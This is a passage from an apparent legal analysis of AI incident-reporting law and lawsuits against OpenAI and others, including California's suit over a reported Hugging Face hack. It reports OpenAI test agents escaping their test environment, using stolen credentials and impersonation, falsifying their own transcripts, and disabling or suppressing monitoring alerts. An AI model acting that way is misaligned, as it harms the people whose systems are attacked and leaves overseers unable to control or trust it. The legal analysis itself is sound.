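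Their analysis dates from July, and later findings have strengthened the evidence of deception. According to LawAI, some agents successfully falsified their own transcripts. Two companies could still honestly disagree about catastrophic risk. LawAI also questions whether the internal model mainly responsible was large enough to count as a "frontier model."

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also concluded that the attack probably fell below the state thresholds. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Legislators created this gap partly on purpose. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that before passing the bill, they narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

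OpenAI reported the attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI is not certain it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on July 9, while the incident was under way.

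In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this less prominent incident to the AI Office, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Companies seem to report incidents more readily when they are already public, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

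A separate weakness is that California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. LawAI has proposed changes to SB 53 after an executive order from California's governor called for a broader definition of reportable incidents. The proposal would make an autonomous cyberattack reportable whether or not it causes harm. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, expressly to discourage willful blindness.

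That last duty addresses the problem that the courts' doctrine handles worst. A state official enforcing it would need to prove only that a reasonable developer would have been watching, not that anyone suspected an attack and looked away.

### The FRONTIER Act and pre-emption

The main federal proposal to require incident reports is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced by late August 2026. Slabe says the bill would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under an earlier bill known as GAAIA. The FRONTIER Act would also create a public federal registry of the largest developers, and congressional auditors would check each year whether the firms auditing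 AI companies were still independent of those companies.

The bill differs most importantly from the state laws in how it defines a critical safety incident. Three of its four triggers require no harm, so a developer could no longer withhold an incident on the grounds that no one was injured. Independent audits would also make it harder to skip a test whose results might be awkward, provided the auditors can choose what to examine.

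The California and New York laws would each let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state agency had designated as at least as strict. California's law, SB 53, also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The scope of any pre-emption matters more to the patient than the reporting deadline does. If Congress replaced only the state reporting rules, she could still sue for negligence under state law, perhaps with better evidence than she has now. If Congress also displaced state tort law, she would have no claim in which to use the audits and incident reports, even if they showed exactly what the developer knew.

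## What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

The main lawsuits over harmful AI models rest on state law, so their progress could depend on what Congress does about pre-emption. None of the plaintiffs discussed here was, like the patient in the hospital case, harmed by a criminal who used a released model for hacking. California's suit against OpenAI comes closest because it concerns hacking, but the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which the company was testing at the time. The suits over released models concern suicide, violence and false or dangerous answers. They are relevant here mainly because of what the claimants say the developer knew, and judges have ruled on that question in two of them.

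### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The complaint's caption cites two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Civil Code section 3494 lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is roughly a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The caption does not cite SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

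Vinyas (2026) explains how the claims fit together in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The alleged unfair practice is developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The alleged fraud includes both OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation to access other people's systems. Under this theory, an agent's deception counts as OpenAI's own business practice, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone.

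Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. If the state can prove the allegation about the safeguards, it is far more damaging than the decade of warnings, because a company can warn about a danger in general and still reasonably believe that its own laboratory is secure.

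The same distinction applies to the losses of control that OpenAI admitted to state officials. The Straits Times quotes Bonta calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". Foreseeability depends partly on how many of them happened before July and whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed them by then. The complaint also describes similar attacks that OpenAI and others identified only afterwards, including some on foreign government databases of sensitive health information. An incident that OpenAI discovered in September cannot show that the company expected the July attack, but it is better evidence that the danger continues, which a judge would want to know before ordering the company to change how it works.

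According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Unlike the managers in the hospital case, who switch off their monitoring, nobody at OpenAI chose to be ignorant, so the agents' interference is poor evidence of willful blindness. But OpenAI has known since October that a lack of alerts may mean an agent has disabled monitoring. If the company ran later tests without checking for that, a court could more easily call it reckless.

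### What California has to prove

The allegation about misleading statements may be easier to prove than the allegation about the attack. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company broke its own policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports, for example, the allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its *Preparedness Framework* calls for. A practice is fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company intended that. So California could win on this claim without proving what OpenAI expected its agents to do.

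Knowledge would still affect the penalty, because the judge must consider how willful the misconduct was when setting the amount. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends even more on what counts as one violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack counted the same way, it would be $3.5 million. If the judge instead counted each person who had seen a misleading statement, and 100,000 people had, it would be $500 million with each person counted once against each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it calls risky, but none of these penalties would compensate victims.

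The nuisance claim depends on how many people the testing endangers. California argues that any product relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state has power grids, hospitals and banks in mind. OpenAI could argue that the attack hit a small number of companies and physically injured nobody. Because the claim rests largely on predicted harm, OpenAI will presumably also reply that it has already reduced the risk. In August it announced more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

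OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that every major lab has identified the same problem. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and the safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison with other labs does little to answer the allegation of misleading statements, because a promise of secure testing looks less accurate if every lab has trouble containing its agents.

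The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Bonta's office announced it in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding knowledge, so withholding records from an investigator would not qualify, even if the state is right. But the missing records may show what OpenAI knew before July.

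### Why a suit about testing says little about release

California's complaint objects that OpenAI trains and experiments with models without the safeguards it uses on its public ones. It doesn't claim that releasing Astra, or any other model that can hack, was careless, and it acknowledges that OpenAI tries to reduce the risks of its public models with those safeguards. A developer accused of a careless release could quote that acknowledgment in its defence, though as an allegation it would carry little weight as evidence.

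No outside criminal came between OpenAI and the attack, so a ruling for California would also establish much less than headlines might suggest about a developer's liability when a customer commits the crime.

Bonta argues that a duty of care begins before anything goes on sale. He told reporters, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". If a court agreed, the ruling would matter most for models that a developer never releases.

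Other states have asked OpenAI for information about the same attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July without adequate safeguards. California's complaint instead describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. The word "released" matters legally because an escape during testing is a failure of containment, not a decision to let outsiders use the model.

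### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

Five months earlier, Florida had sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally over a released product. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in Highlands County, relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common-law claims that include public nuisance. It disclaims any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in state court.

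Florida alleges much more varied harms than California does. It blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves, humiliating professionals who relied on it and getting children addicted. It says OpenAI caused these harms by racing to win the AI market "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Such general knowledge proves little, because a company could know that its chatbot invents facts without knowing that it would help anyone plan a shooting.

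In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and of suppressing the internal ones. Someone who suppresses a warning has usually read it, so Florida is alleging actual knowledge and would not need to rely on willful blindness. The strength of the evidence depends on what the warnings were about. A memo reporting that one feature was harming teenagers would be strong evidence, much stronger than a memo complaining that the company was moving too fast.

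Florida's claim against Altman depends on his own decisions. The state alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and directed its safety policies, and it calls his conduct reckless and willful. If Florida can prove this, it would not have to argue about whether employees' knowledge counts as the company's.

Florida also alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted". A formal aiding-and-abetting claim would probably have to meet a requirement like the one in *Taamneh*, that the company culpably took part in someone else's wrongdoing. Consumer-protection law has no such requirement, so the state can argue instead that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and able to do almost anything, including help with health care, without disclosing how often it is wrong. The complaint cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots'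 answers about world events.

Publishing alarming test results, for example in a system card, puts a developer in a much better position against a deception claim, even if it hurts the developer against a negligence claim. OpenAI's announcement that Astra could break into well-defended systems made it hard to claim that the company had hidden that ability.

A 2001 Florida appeals court decision weighs against Florida's nuisance claim. The court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's suit against gun manufacturers, which had no control over what people did with their guns. OpenAI can less easily argue that it lacks control, because it hosts ChatGPT and can monitor, limit or end a conversation.

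Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and used large identical passages, but filed separately. According to Boone, the states allege that ChatGPT harmed children, gave adults dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. Because the complaints share so much text, they are not independent investigations, though the courts may still reach different decisions.

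### British Columbia and a particular user

On September 21, 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the attacker in the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting (AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026)). The province asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026)). Victims' families have also sued over the shooting.

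OpenAI said after the shooting that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 and had considered telling the police, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. If that account is right, staff examined a particular user and judged the danger, so the company did not avoid looking. The province says they should have acted on that judgement. OpenAI's knowledge of this user is much closer to the hospital's report of an attacking account than to a published capability evaluation.

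Even so, knowing about a user does not necessarily create a duty to warn anyone else. If California law applies, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) will probably come up. In that case, the state's highest court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill some unidentified child in the neighbourhood. The province would have to argue that OpenAI's relationship with its users is enough like a therapist's with patients, and that the threat was specific enough to act on.

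Causation is the other difficulty, because the province would ordinarily have to show that a call to the police probably would have prevented the shooting, not just that it could have. The conversations might help by showing what OpenAI could have told the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the company refused to hand them over, though a court could order it to (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

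An equivalent hacking case would be easier in one respect, because a developer that sees an account probing a hospital's network knows who the target is and can stop that use of its model without contacting anyone.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They brought claims including negligence and strict product liability over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

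The Raines make two allegations about OpenAI's knowledge. They say OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into about a week to launch ahead of a Google product. They also say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or brought in a person.

The flags are the better evidence about Adam himself, but they raise the problem of alerts that nobody reads. The flags are easier to use in a negligence claim, where the Raines can argue that a careful company would have made them trigger some action. The Raines strengthened their complaint in October 2025 by alleging that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm conversations before Adam died. If true, this would support punitive damages more strongly than a rushed test would, because it would mean that someone considered the safeguard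 and chose to relax it.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said it had tested the model thoroughly before release, that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. The two accounts of the testing could both be true, since a company can run every planned test in a week. The Raines would need to show what a longer programme would have found. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable over long conversations, which helps the Raines somewhat, but a jury would still have to decide whether more testing in 2024 would have revealed this.

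The argument that Adam misused the product has the same weakness as the argument that a jailbreak excuses a developer, because the safeguards were there partly to keep distressed users from harming themselves.

### What judges have ruled

The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots playing characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company and its founders. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

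Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, she declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let the negligence claims proceed, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the service to the public. That reasoning helps those who argue that knowing about a danger amounts to notice of harm, but she was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

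Conway's ruling on Google is more relevant to liability based on knowledge. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, relying partly on safety concerns that Google staff had raised about the founders' earlier chatbot work. Conway thought it plausible that Google actually knew the company was distributing a defective product. She did not require Google to have known about Garcia's son.

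The alleged wrong in *Garcia* was the release itself, which Google could know about without knowing any of the users. The case therefore offers less support than it first appears to for basing liability on general knowledge. In the hospital case, the wrong is the hacker's attack. *Garcia* is thus a greater threat to a cloud provider that helps release a model the provider knows is defective than to a developer whose customer turns out to be a criminal.

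Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so no jury tested her allegations.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters argued that a prudent company would not release a system that invents damaging statements about people. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for any false output no matter how much care it took, which would amount to strict liability. She also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular statement was false.

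In *Walters*, knowing that a model tends to make mistakes was not enough to make its release negligent. The decision only partly applies to hacking. Defamation has special rules to protect speech, OpenAI had warned users about false answers, and the journalist who received the false answer did not believe it. An on-screen warning can protect a reader from a false statement, but it can't protect a hospital from a cyberattack. The judge's reasoning is still a problem for a claimant who can show only that the developer knew what its model could do, because the claimant must also identify a precaution the company should have taken.

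### The kinds of knowledge claimants allege

| What the developer allegedly knew | Where it appears | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | California's suit | Harm of this kind was foreseeable | Whether the safeguards were reasonable |
| A defect in the product or its safeguards | Florida, *Raine*, *Garcia* | The release or the warnings were careless | Whether fixing it would have prevented the harm |
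| One user's conduct | British Columbia, *Raine* | The developer should have acted on that account | Whether a person knew, and whom the developer had to protect |
| Earlier incidents | California's suit | Conscious disregard of a repeated failure | Whether they came first and had the same cause |

Only California's suit centres on a model's hacking ability, and even that suit also alleges that the safeguards were inadequate. Claimants' lawyers seem to have concluded that they can't win a case on capability alone. None of the allegations described here is a classic claim of willful blindness. The closest is the allegation that testing was shortened, but the Raines allege that the motive was speed.

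In the hospital case, the developer would hold the documents that could help the patient most, such as internal reports of jailbreaks and logs of the attacker's account. She might have to survive a motion to dismiss before she could ask for them.
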